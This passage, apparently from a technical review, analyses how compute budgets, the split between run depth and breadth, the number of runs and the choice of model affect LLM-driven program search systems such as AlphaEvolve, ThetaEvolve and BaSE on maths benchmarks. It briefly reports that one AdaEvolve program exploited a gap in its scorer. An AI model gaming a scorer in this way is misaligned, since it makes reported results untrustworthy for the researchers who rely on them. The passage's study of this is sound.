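That result matters when comparing budgets, because two runs with the same number of samples but different prompts can differ more than two runs with very different budgets. The same team found that subject experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts, and that people got better at prompting with practice.

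A more recent AlphaEvolve project, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), reports the variation between complete runs, which the earlier papers mostly left out. The project used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write C++ code that plays many different games from their rules alone. One population of programs contained general search procedures, and 50 others each contained rules of thumb for one training game. The system scored each new search procedure by having it play games using the rules of thumb that the other populations had produced so far.

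The team ran this whole process five times and compared the resulting procedures with 15 established algorithms. PUCT, the search rule in the chess and Go program AlphaZero, served as the reference:

| Set of games | Share of games in which the evolved procedure ranked above PUCT (mean ± standard error over five runs) |
|---|---|
| 50 training games | 65.2% ± 1.7 |
| 19 held-out games | 62.2% ± 3.7 |
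| 360 automatically generated games | 70.4% ± 1.1 |
| 17 games with trained neural networks | 52.9% ± 8.0 |

The first three advantages are several standard errors above 50%, and the fourth is consistent with no advantage. The five runs arrived at different formulas. For example, one dropped logarithms from the rule for exploring new moves, while another changed how results travel back up the search tree. But the formulas were similar in strength, so in this case the score was much more reproducible than the program. Li and colleagues list the substantial compute required as a limitation. All five runs used the same design, so the spread measures reliability and doesn't show what a larger budget would have added.

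### More threads: sooner, but with more calls

Georgiev and colleagues varied one form of compute directly by running AlphaEvolve on a single problem with 2, 5, 10 or 20 parallel threads. The threads call the language model for new programs and work semi-independently, but they share results and build on one another's best constructions.

The autocorrelation problem is to find the largest constant C such that, for every non-negative function f, the peak of f convolved with itself is at least C times the square of the integral of f over the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. A function whose convolution is unusually flat gives a low upper bound on C, so the search looks for functions that lower the best known bound. Before AlphaEvolve, C was known to lie between 1.28 and 1.50992. The score is fast to compute and reflects small improvements in the function.

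The published curves are averages over different numbers of repeats:

| Threads per run | Runs averaged | Threads in all runs together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |

Each group used 200 threads in total, so the four groups made model calls at about the same combined rate. However, the average for 20 threads comes from only ten runs, so it is the most susceptible to chance.

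Runs with 20 threads consistently passed the best bound in the literature much sooner than runs with 2 threads, but they used more model calls in total. Georgiev and colleagues describe these findings as noisy.

Doubling the threads roughly doubles the rate of calls, so 20 threads make calls about ten times as fast as 2 threads. The 20-thread run used more calls in total to reach the target, so its speed-up must have been less than tenfold. If it was fivefold, for example, the run used about twice as many calls. The processor time spent on scoring rises in proportion, because every proposal gets the same fixed time.

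The formula for dependent steps predicts this pattern, since two threads can find the same improvement, which wastes one of the calls. But the experiment covers only one problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call simple, and stops at 20 threads, so it doesn't support extending the speed-up to hundreds or thousands of threads.

### Open systems: from 150 programs to 204,800

Lange and colleagues used 150 proposals to beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles, which cost roughly $12 at the run's average of about 12.5 proposals per dollar. They describe three phases in the best score. It rose quickly while the programs acquired basic methods for choosing the radii, then improved in small steps over a longer period as they adopted constrained optimisation. In the final phase, restarts polished the best solutions. The final program arranges the circles in a spiral with some at corners and edges,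 alternates a gradient-based optimiser with simulated annealing, and rotates whole rings of circles to escape from poor arrangements.

ShinkaEvolve's other experiments used even fewer generations, but the number of generations doesn't reflect much of the compute. One experiment spent 75 generations improving a procedure for solving competition maths problems with a small language model. Each candidate procedure attempted 30 problems three times and could make up to ten model calls per attempt, or 900 calls in total. If each generation scored one candidate, the whole search could use up to 67,500 calls. Another experiment spent 50 generations on each of ten programming contests, but every search started from the best program that a different AI system, ALE-Agent, had already found, and the 50 generations don't include the compute used to find it.

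*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. It builds on OpenEvolve but replaces the usual group of commercial models with one small open model of 1.5 or 8 billion parameters. At each step, the model writes 16 new versions of each of 32 parent programs, or 512 programs in total. According to Xing and colleagues, a single run processes 204,800 candidates, equivalent to 400 steps. Each answer may be up to 16,384 tokens, so one run could generate up to 3.4 billion tokens. The main experiments repeated each setting three times with different random seeds.

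A search of this size needs a larger program database. OpenEvolve's default database holds 70 programs, and a single ThetaEvolve step would fill it seven times over. Wang and colleagues enlarged the database to 10,000 programs and found that this improved the final result as the budget grew. With a small budget, a small database works better and makes faster progress early on. The best settings therefore depend on the budget, and a curve measured with the same settings at every budget will underestimate the method at either small or large budgets.

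ThetaEvolve can also train the model during the search. After each step, it uses the scores of the 512 programs as rewards and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring edits more likely. Answers without a usable edit get negative rewards, as do programs identical to one already in the database. Without the penalty for duplicates, copying the best program would be the safe choice, because most real changes near the record lower the score. With the same number of samples, search with training consistently beat search without it across two models and four mathematical problems. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not trained on. These comparisons don't count the extra compute needed for training.

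With the 8-billion-parameter model, ThetaEvolve found a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve, with and without training. It also lowered the upper bound on the autocorrelation constant, the subject of the thread experiment, from AlphaEvolve's 1.503164 to 1.503133. AlphaEvolve's own improvement, from 1.50992, was about 200 times larger.

OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve are harder to compare with the other systems. OpenEvolve's announced circle-packing run went well beyond 100 generations and changed settings partway through, so it has no single budget for a fixed setup. Xing and colleagues point out that the CodeEvolve paper gives only its best result. They ran OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve themselves, with 512 model calls per run, ten runs per setting, and open models instead of commercial ones.

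ShinkaEvolve set a circle-packing record with 150 proposals, but one of their results shows that this success carried over poorly to another task. The Heilbronn triangle task is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this task, with the open model Qwen3-8B and more than three times as many calls, ShinkaEvolve reached on average 0.738 of the best published value. Both the problem and the model had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

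### Why the best results do not form a scaling curve

It is tempting to plot these results on one chart, with budget along the bottom and score up the side. For the 26 circles, the data would be:

| System | Models | Programs | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Several commercial models | 150 | 2.63598283 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Thousands (typical for the system) | 2.63586276 |
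| ThetaEvolve | One open model, 8 billion parameters | 204,800 per run, three runs | 2.63598308 |

In the chart, the score first falls as the budget grows and then rises again. ThetaEvolve used about 1,400 times as many programs as ShinkaEvolve and scored 0.00000025 higher. The systems also differ in several ways besides budget, so this comparison doesn't establish that extra compute is nearly useless here.

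The most obvious difference between the systems is the model. ThetaEvolve used one far smaller than the commercial models, so its large budget may have compensated for weaker proposals. Wang and colleagues note that their packing looks close to ShinkaEvolve's, while AlphaEvolve's is a different, symmetric arrangement. The two open systems may have reached the same optimum or nearly the same one, in which case no budget could have separated their results.

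The scorers also differ. AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap between circles, while OpenEvolve's, which ThetaEvolve inherited, allows errors of up to one millionth. Shrinking every radius by a millionth makes a packing strictly valid and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026. ThetaEvolve's result would then be about 2.635957, still better than AlphaEvolve's. But the correction is about 100 times larger than ThetaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve's published figure, so the order of those two depends on details of the check. For one of the autocorrelation problems, Wang and colleagues found and corrected errors in the scoring function that AlphaEvolve's developers had published, so ThetaEvolve's and AlphaEvolve's results on that problem are not comparable.

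Each figure also depends on the number of runs behind it, which Xing and colleagues name as the main weakness of such comparisons. Suppose two systems are equally good, and single runs of either score 2.620 on average with a standard deviation of 0.010. If one team reports a single run and the other reports the best of ten, the second will look better by about 0.015 on average. By comparison, the whole improvement from the best value before AlphaEvolve to the current record is 0.002.

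Decisions about when to stop and what to publish also distort the chart. A team that breaks a record after 150 programs has little reason to publish a run of 15,000 that ends at the same score, and a team that generates 15,000 programs without breaking a record may publish nothing. The published program counts therefore depend partly on success, and the chart lacks the runs that would show how often a search of a given size fails.

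Measuring how results scale with compute requires testing the same model, prompt, starting program and scorer at several budgets, with enough runs at each budget to average out luck. Xing and colleagues did this with budgets from 8 to 512 calls and ten runs per setting. The best average score rose smoothly with compute for every model. However, one ThetaEvolve run used 400 times their largest budget, and AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples. The best-controlled measurements therefore cover smaller budgets than those that produced most of the famous results.

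### What a curve from one run can show

Many papers plot the best score so far against the number of programs generated in a run. These curves avoid some of the problems above because the model and the scorer stay the same throughout. ShinkaEvolve's three phases come from such a curve. A single run may stay flat for a long time and then jump, so a flat ending is weak evidence that the method has reached its limit.

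A system designed to generate 10,000 programs will also often do worse after its first 500 than a system designed to generate only 500, because it may keep a large and varied database that helps only late in the search.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to compare two budgets directly. The study used GPT-4o to write programs that land a simulated spacecraft by firing its engines, and it compared three ways of prompting the model. Each program's score was its average reward over ten landing attempts, and an attempt counted as a success if its reward reached 200. The method labeled FunSearch in the table is the study's own use of FunSearch's prompting style and is unrelated to the original's million-sample searches.

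| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9.1 ± 33.8 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6.2 ± 51.2 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 66.6 ± 56.1 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, extended | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |

EvoEngineer's lead at 45 calls probably comes from giving the model statistics about how earlier programs failed. The average curves of both EvoEngineer and EoH were still rising when the 45-call runs ended. Guo and colleagues conclude that going from 45 to 200 calls more than doubled the reward and raised the landing rate from 40% to 70%.

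The 45-call figures are averages over five runs, but the 200-call figure has no spread and equals the score of the single best program analysed in the study. If the ± values are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normal, the best of five 45-call runs should score about 132 (66.6 + 1.16 × 56.1). Those five runs would use 225 calls in total, slightly more than the 200-call run, which reached 143.6. With a spread this large, one 200-call run can't establish that the longer search was better.

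## Dividing a fixed budget between long runs and many runs

Anyone running a program search on a limited budget has to choose between one long run and several short ones, as in the spacecraft example. A third option is to make more proposals in each round. K separate runs of T rounds, with N proposals per round and one proposal per call, use K × T × N model calls. A budget of 512 calls therefore allows one run of 512 rounds with one proposal per round, one run of 64 rounds with 8 proposals per round, or eight runs of 64 rounds with one proposal per round.

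A long run lets later proposals build on earlier ones. Splitting the budget across many runs gives the search several tries at the same next step, and because the runs share nothing, a poor early choice in one can't hold back the others.

### Splitting 512 calls within one run

In May 2026, Xing and colleagues measured the tradeoff between depth and breadth with a deliberately simple search without islands. In each round the model writes N rewrites of the best program so far, and a rewrite replaces that program only if it scores strictly higher. They tried budgets from 8 to 512 calls, and at each budget they varied the depth, or number of rounds, from 1, 2, 4 up to a pure chain with one proposal per round. They repeated every setting ten times. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of the open Qwen3 family, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the two smallest Qwen3 models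 only up to 128 calls.

The tasks were the 26-circle problem, the Heilbronn triangle problem with 11 points, and MinMaxDist, which asks for 16 points in the plane that maximize the ratio of the smallest to the largest distance between them. For each model, the compute at a given number of calls varied by less than 15% across depths, so splits can be compared fairly by number of calls.

The best average score rose smoothly with budget, but the curve slightly overstates the method's performance because it uses whichever split scored best at each budget, and the highest of several noisy averages is usually high partly by chance. The smoothness also comes partly from averaging over ten runs.

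The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B with 512 calls, where 1.0 equals the best published value:

| Rounds × proposals per round | Circle packing | MinMaxDist | Heilbronn triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 1 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.644 |
| 256 × 2 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 0.678 |
| 128 × 4 | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.550 |
| 64 × 8 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.549 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.339 |

On circle packing, all five splits are within 0.01 of one another. That difference is small on this scale, but it equals about 0.024 in the sum of the radii, roughly ten times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the earlier record. On MinMaxDist, the pure chain does worst and a moderate breadth does best. On the Heilbronn task, a single round of 512 proposals does far worse than the other four splits, which differ from one another only within the noise, since each average has a standard error of about 0.07.

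Breadth also reduces wall-clock time. On circle packing, 64 rounds of 8 scored about 0.006 lower than the chain of 512 rounds but needed only an eighth as many rounds.

### A formula for depth and breadth

Xing and colleagues then fitted a formula to the whole grid of splits and budgets, with V for the average best score:

log(1 − V) = b0 + a log T + b log N + c (log T)(log N)

The logarithms are natural, and 1 − V is the gap to the best published value. The coefficients a and b set how fast the gap shrinks as depth and breadth grow. A negative c means depth and breadth reinforce each other, so a balanced split works better than either extreme.

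For circle packing with Qwen3-8B, the fit gave b0 = −0.020, a = −0.602, b = −0.496 and c = −0.027. For a chain of 64 rounds with one proposal each, log N is zero, so the logarithm of the gap is −0.020 − 0.602 × 4.159 = −2.52, and the gap is about 0.08. For one round of 64 proposals, the logarithm is −0.020 − 0.496 × 4.159 = −2.08, and the gap is about 0.125. Reaching a gap of 0.08 in a single round would take about 156 proposals instead of 64.

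Doubling the depth at N = 1 multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.602), or about 0.66, so halving the gap takes about 3.2 times as many rounds. The gap follows a power law, so it never stops shrinking, but each tenfold reduction takes about 46 times as many rounds.

This formula is not reliable for record-breaking scores, because Xing and colleagues fitted it after seeing the results and only to settings with V below 0.97. On circle packing, 0.97 corresponds to a sum of radii of about 2.556, barely above the 2.541 of the naive grid, so the fit describes how a search gets from a poor packing to a mediocre one. For the chain of 512 rounds, the formula predicts V ≈ 0.977, but the measured average was 0.997, which is about seven times closer to 1. The record is also slightly above the reference value of 2.635, so V can exceed 1, where log(1 − V) is undefined.

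The formula does better on MinMaxDist, where c is −0.106 and clearly different from zero. For the four splits from 512 × 1 to 64 × 8, it predicts averages of 0.85, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95, and the measured averages are 0.82, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95. For 512 calls, it puts the best depth at about 15 rounds of 33 proposals. Choosing a depth twice or half the best one enlarges the gap by only 5%, while being off by a factor of eight enlarges it by 58%.

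In theory, the best depth on such a task should grow with the square root of the budget, so a fourfold budget would double both depth and breadth. But this prediction follows from the form of the equation. Xing and colleagues don't treat it as a finding because the best depths they measured fluctuated as the budget grew and were inconsistent across models.

On circle packing, c is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49), and the total budget alone explains 78% of the variation in log(1 − V), against 81% for the full formula. The split matters more on MinMaxDist, where the budget alone explains 74% and the full formula 92%. For Llama on circle packing, the formula explains only 33%. Xing and colleagues call the formula a descriptive summary and leave open whether it carries over to new tasks, so anyone with a new problem would have to measure the coefficients first.

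### Runs that stall

Individual runs end differently, which is not visible in the averages. Xing and colleagues read the programs from ten Qwen3-8B runs per task, all with 512 rounds of one proposal each, to find out why some runs stopped improving.

On circle packing, the model wrote two kinds of program. One kind places the circles in rows by a hand-written rule and never scored above about 0.89. The other passes a starting layout to a numerical optimiser and can reach about 1.0. In one run, the model first used an optimiser at generation 13, which immediately raised the score from 0.56 to 0.84, and the run reached 0.998 by generation 24. In another run, the model first used an optimiser at generation 438, after 110 generations stuck at 0.82, and the score immediately rose to 0.98.

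On MinMaxDist, accepted programs that called an optimiser averaged 0.59, while the others averaged 0.73. The best family of programs needs no optimisation and scores 0.9603 by placing 5 points on an inner ring and 11 on an outer one. One run accepted an optimiser program with a score of 0.67 at generation 8, and none of its remaining 504 proposals beat it.

The Heilbronn runs had an extra problem, because any point outside the triangle makes the score zero. One run settled at generation 46 on a program that searched a square containing the triangle and penalised points outside the triangle without ruling them out. Of the 466 programs that followed, 465 scored zero.

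In each case the run adopted one kind of program early and kept refining it. More depth helps if that kind is the right one and is mostly wasted if it isn't. Breadth raises the chance that the right kind appears in the first rounds, which probably explains why it helped on MinMaxDist, where good programs were rarer. Separate runs also raise that chance, and they are more independent. Three of the ten MinMaxDist runs found the two-ring arrangement. At that rate, five runs would include at least one success 83% of the time, and ten runs 97% of the time. The run that Xing and colleagues describe in detail found the arrangement at generation 19, and the remaining 493 of its 512 calls did not improve its score.

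Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, proved that a run's best score so far does not determine its chances of improving. Two runs can reach the same score through different earlier programs. Because those programs appear in the prompts, the model's next proposals differ, and so do the odds of an improvement. Of the two circle-packing runs, the one at 0.56 was a single step from a breakthrough, while the one at 0.82 was more than a hundred steps away. Ellis and Castro conclude that a single curve can't show whether a search is near its ceiling or short of budget, and that only independent repeats and comparisons across settings can. For example, if changing the search method leaves the scores unchanged, the search is probably near the limit of what the model can produce.

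One study tested its framework in more than 760 runs of 60 iterations each on three hard programming problems. No model or search method was consistently best, and the simplest method sometimes beat the most elaborate.

A language model's tendency to repeat itself may add to the stalling. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes chains in which a model rewrote its own last program 300 times, with no selection by score. Most chains visited far fewer than 300 different programs and kept returning to the same few forms. This happened in 120 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and again across seven models from three companies, though the strength of the effect depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. The chains don't show whether selection by score would weaken or strengthen this tendency, but they make it less safe to assume that late proposals in a run are as novel as early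 ones.

### Moving calls to the promising runs

If runs stall at random, an obvious remedy is to start several and stop giving compute to the ones that make no progress. Xing and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play. Here each machine is a run, and each pull is one more step in that run. By default, their method, BaSE, keeps ten runs going and uses one of three standard rules to choose among them. One rule, for example, picks the run with the highest total of its average score so far and a bonus that is larger for runs with fewer calls.

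Xing and colleagues report that BaSE raised the mean score by 12.3% at 512 calls, across eight combinations of model and task. This compares the best of the three rules in each combination, which averaged 0.898, with the best of OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which averaged 0.799. When they shared the calls evenly among the ten runs, the average was 0.844. So a little under half of the gain comes from having ten runs, and the rest from deciding adaptively where the calls go.

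More than a third of the total gain comes from Llama on the Heilbronn task, where BaSE scored 0.44 (standard error 0.21) and the best of the three island systems scored 0.15. Without this combination, the overall gain falls to about 8%. BaSE reached 0.44 with four proposals per round. With one, two or eight, all three rules did worse on this task than the plain search without a bandit.

The case for shifting calls looks stronger on speed. On MinMaxDist with Qwen3-8B, one rule took 92 generations for at least 90% of resampled results to reach a score of 0.95. The plain search took 485 generations and more than five times the compute to meet the same standard. There was little left to gain on circle packing, where several methods already score above 0.99.

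The number of runs has its own optimum. With the same 512 calls on MinMaxDist, the average-plus-bonus rule scored as follows:

| Runs sharing 512 calls | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.960 |
| 20 | 0.960 |
| 50 | 0.863 |

With two runs, both can stall, while with 50, each gets about ten calls on average, which leaves little room to refine a good start. Between these extremes, the score plateaus at that of the two-ring arrangement, so adding runs doesn't help once there are enough to find it. On the Heilbronn task, where good programs keep improving for hundreds of rounds, the same rule did best with two or five runs (0.81) and fell to 0.63 with 50.

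### Forty runs of 200 iterations

Xing and colleagues mostly divided a budget within one run. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026), Tal Oved and colleagues at IBM Research studied how to divide a larger budget between more runs and longer runs. They tested three search strategies, all using GPT-5 mini: OpenEvolve; EvoX, which changes its own selection rule during a run; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search to recent progress. They ran each strategy 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, or 8,000 proposals per strategy per task.

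The logs were enough to calculate the expected result of any smaller experiment without running it. The estimate for five runs of 60 iterations is the average best score over all possible sets of five runs, with every run cut off at iteration 60. If only three runs existed, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the three possible pairs would have best scores of 2, 3 and 3, so the expected best of two runs would be about 2.67.

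The table lists the best split (runs × iterations) for three systems tasks. PRISM schedules requests to language-model servers, Cloudcast plans cheap data broadcasts, and transaction scheduling orders transactions so they finish sooner.

| Task and limit on proposals | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 8,000 | 32 × 60 | 32 × 171 | 40 × 136 |
| PRISM, about 800 | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
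| Cloudcast, 8,000 | 40 × 134 | 40 × 158 | 40 × 83 |
| Cloudcast, about 800 | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Transaction scheduling, 8,000 | 40 × 158 | 40 × 159 | 38 × 40 |
| Transaction scheduling, about 800 | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

With about 800 proposals, six of the nine best splits use between four and seven runs of more than 110 iterations each. With 8,000, the best splits use 32 to 40 runs. The grid partly forces this second pattern, because it ends at 40 runs and 200 iterations, so only 40 runs of 200 iterations can use all 8,000 proposals. The experiment can't show whether 20 runs of 400 iterations would have done better.

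Forty runs of 200 iterations can show where longer runs stopped helping within that limit. AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling reached its best result with 38 runs of 40 iterations, or 1,520 of the 8,000 proposals, but its top program exploited a gap in the scorer, so this isn't a clean example. EvoX on PRISM stopped improving at 60 iterations without that problem, but it had almost nothing to gain. Its expected score at full depth was 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with forty. AdaEvolve on Cloudcast, which stopped improving at iteration 83, is perhaps the most informative case. However, that figure marks the last improvement in the best of 40 runs, a single event that could easily have come later in another batch.

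The ranking of strategies also depends on how many runs each one gets. On Cloudcast, with scores in thousandths:

| Strategy | Expected score, 1 run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX goes from last to first, probably because its runs vary more. The best of 40 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if the scores were roughly normal, these figures would imply a standard deviation of about 0.29 for EvoX and 0.04 for AdaEvolve. EvoX would then overtake AdaEvolve at around six runs. A strategy that usually does badly but occasionally does very well is a good choice only when the budget allows many runs.

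The Heilbronn task shows a smaller reversal, with AdaEvolve ahead at one run and EvoX at forty. On circle packing the order didn't change, but more runs improved the results considerably. EvoX runs of 200 iterations averaged 2.614, and the best of forty reached 2.636, the known best value. OpenEvolve runs averaged 2.547, and the best of forty reached 2.623, so even 8,000 proposals left it short of the value that FunSearch-style systems were meant to beat.

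Oved and colleagues also checked how often a smaller experiment would have ranked the methods differently from the full one. Adding runs corrected the ranking steadily, while adding iterations corrected it only late. Many papers in this field compare methods on one to three runs, so some of their rankings would probably change with more runs.

### Controllers that react to the budget

These splits are fixed in advance, except the bandit's, which changes only which run gets the next call. Two other systems adjust the search itself as it uses the budget.

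TurboEvolve, by Yang and colleagues, adjusts how many programs it requests per model call. Compared with plain OpenEvolve at the same number of evaluated programs, it made 73.3% fewer calls and cost 71.3% less on average, and it ended with better scores on 13 of 16 combinations of task and model. On circle packing with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cost of 800 programs fell from $22.51 to $1.12. Most of the reduction in calls comes from requesting several programs at once, while adjusting the number mainly helps the search reach good scores sooner. After 800 programs, the adaptive version and a version that always requested three had the same average score, 2.635983, but the adaptive version reached 2.635 much sooner.

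CostAda, the method from *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, takes the price of each step into account. If two steps each raise the score by 0.03 but one costs six times as much because of a longer prompt, CostAda favours the cheaper one, whereas a controller based only on progress rates them equally. It also tracks the remaining budget. Early on, it gives credit for improving a weaker group of programs that might later overtake the leader. As the budget runs out, it shifts the credit towards improvements to the overall best.

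The same paper proves a worst-case result for controllers that ignore cost. If ten groups of programs are equally productive but steps in nine of them cost six times as much as in the tenth, such a controller can end up with no more than about 27% of the attainable gain when the budget is large. Real searches are less extreme. On a signal-processing task, the cost of a step varied four- to sixfold within a run, but in a less unfavorable pattern.

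In the experiments, every method had a budget of $1 per run with GLM-5 or $5 with GPT-5.4, on eight tasks. CostAda had the best average final score in all 16 combinations of task and model. In 13 of them, it matched the final score of the stronger of AdaEvolve and EvoX with at most half the budget. Each average comes from only three runs, which is few given how much the ranking of methods can change between one run and forty. With GPT-5.4 on circle packing, for instance, CostAda averaged 2.6248 and AdaEvolve 2.6196, with standard deviations of 0.0046 and 0.0030.

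CostAda also did better when its budget was set low from the start. Runs given $0.50 matched or beat the $1 runs at the same amount spent in 14 of 16 comparisons. Results from a truncated long run can therefore underestimate what a short run would have achieved, at least for a system that plans its spending. EvoX and AdaEvolve don't take the remaining budget into account, so the replayed grid of 40 runs by 200 iterations is probably fair to them.

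## What a larger or better language model buys

The choice of model also matters on a dollar budget, because one call to a strong model can cost as much as dozens of calls to a weak one. The strong model is worth its price if the exchange rate, the number of weak-model calls that achieve as much as one strong-model call, is higher than the ratio of their prices. If the weak model costs a twentieth as much per call, it is the better buy at an exchange rate of 2 and the worse one at 100. Brown and colleagues' curves for models of the same family differ mainly by a horizontal shift, which implies a roughly constant exchange rate. In program search, the rate is about 2 on an easy problem, but on some harder ones no number of weak-model calls achieves as much as one strong-model call.

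### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch's results were "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", provided the model had been trained on enough code. They compared Codey with StarCoder, an open model for code. Seventeen months later, Novikov and colleagues listed "no benefit from larger" models as a property of FunSearch and reported that AlphaEvolve performs better with better models.

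Their evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. The full AlphaEvolve combines the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash with the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, and one reduced version used a single small model instead. Novikov and colleagues tested it on the search for faster matrix multiplication algorithms, with three runs per target, and plotted the average result against the fraction of the compute budget spent. They also tested four other versions, one without feedback from earlier programs, one without background material in the prompt, one without automatic prompt improvement, and one restricted to a single function. The full system beat all five by margins they call significant. They did not test the small-model version on the second ablation task, the kissing problem.

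The version with a single small model lacks both the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro and the variety of a mixture. No version used Gemini 2.0 Pro alone, so the ablation can't separate the two effects. The budget axis also has no unit. If both versions made the same number of calls, the small-model version used much less compute, and a comparison at equal compute might look different.

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve findings are compatible, mainly because a better model could contribute little in FunSearch. The model filled in only 10 to 20 lines of a fixed skeleton, and its prompt contained almost nothing about the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. AlphaEvolve's longer programs and richer prompts let a stronger model contribute more.

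Large sample counts can also hide differences between models. If one model makes a needed improvement once in 10,000 samples and another once in 20,000, both are practically certain to succeed with a million samples, but with 5,000 their chances are 39% and 22%. FunSearch's hardest experiment succeeded in 4 of 140 runs. A model twice as good would have succeeded in about 8, and chance alone often produces a gap of four, so even this experiment was too small to reveal a twofold difference.

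### Fifteen to thirty times the price for half the calls

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive language model in AlphaEvolve on the autocorrelation problem. They did 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The expensive model made better suggestions and often reached better scores in fewer steps. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls.

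If the calls are equally long, a call to the cheap model costs between 1/15 and 1/30 as much as a call to the expensive one, so making twice as many calls to the cheap model costs 7% to 13% as much. Using the cheap model across many runs was the cheapest way to beat the best published bound, at a few dollars in total. If that total was $3, the expensive model would have cost $22 to $45 with half as many calls. The cheap model would cost less overall until it needed 15 to 30 times as many calls.

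This calculation leaves out the cost of scoring each proposal. Twice as many proposals cost twice as much to score, so the cheap model is cheaper overall only if scoring one proposal costs less than about nine-tenths of a call to the expensive model. At four cents per core-hour, scoring for 100 seconds on one core costs about a tenth of a cent, which hardly matters. At the same rate, the 100 compute-hours that AlphaEvolve can spend scoring a proposal would cost $4, and halving the number of proposals would save more than almost any reduction in model cost.

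The factor of two comes from a problem that Georgiev and colleagues call simple, and they say the ratio tends to be larger on harder problems. On Nikodym sets, where an expert's hint had made a large difference, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. They suspect that stronger models matter more on problems that need deeper mathematical insight.

### Different sizes at equal compute

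Xing and colleagues compared model sizes by compute instead of price, using the same simple search as in their study of depth and breadth. For each budget, they plotted the highest average score that any split between depth and breadth achieved against effective FLOPs. On MinMaxDist, the curves for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincide (R² = 0.94). On circle packing, the curves for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models coincide below the ceiling (R² = 0.93).

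The overlap covers a modest range. The 4-billion-parameter model was run for at most 128 calls, which take as much arithmetic as 64 calls to the 8-billion model or 37 to the 14-billion one, if all calls are equally long. At those budgets, Xing and colleagues' fitted formulas give average MinMaxDist scores of about 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. At 128 calls each, they give 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91. Model size made little difference to the score in this range, whether the budgets were matched by FLOPs or by calls, so the agreement at equal FLOPs is weaker evidence for a general law than an R² of 0.94 suggests.

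The agreement also breaks down for models that struggle with a task. The table gives the best average score over all depths at the largest budget tested, with dashes where there is no reported result:

| Model | Calls per run | Circle packing | MinMaxDist | Heilbronn triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 128 | 0.615 | 0.748 | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 128 | 0.790 | 0.906 | – |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 512 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.672 |
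| Qwen3, 14 billion | 512 | 0.980 | 0.981 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 512 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.253 |

On circle packing, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.79 with 128 calls. The same amount of computation allows 64 calls to the 8-billion-parameter model, and the formula fitted to that model predicts a score of about 0.92. Extending the smaller model's formula far beyond the tested range, it would need about 11,000 calls to reach 0.92, even with the best split. This crude extrapolation implies that one call to the larger model is worth about 170 calls to the smaller one, though it takes only twice the computation.

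Parameter count alone doesn't explain the gaps. Llama 3.1 is the same size as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but trails it on all three tasks. One difference is that Xing and colleagues ran Qwen3 in its thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, so a Qwen3 call probably also used more tokens. On circle packing with 512 calls, the 14-billion model even finished slightly behind the 8-billion one.

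Ability also affects whether a model can use feedback. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, several rounds were not significantly better than one large round on either task. For the 4-billion-parameter model, several rounds raised the MinMaxDist score from 0.694 to 0.906, but the gain on circle packing could be due to chance. On the Heilbronn task, Llama fell below the threshold with OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, which each made ten runs of 512 calls without producing a valid arrangement of points. The plain search reached 0.25 with the same model, so the threshold depends on the search as well as the model.

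### Ten times the proposals from a small model

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. A harness is everything around the model, such as the rule for choosing parents and the number of proposals per round. Their baseline harness always rewrites the best program so far, and they ran it 100 times per task with each small model and 30 times with each large one. The table shows the expected best score of five runs, in percent. The last column is the second autocorrelation inequality, which is related to the problem in the price experiment.

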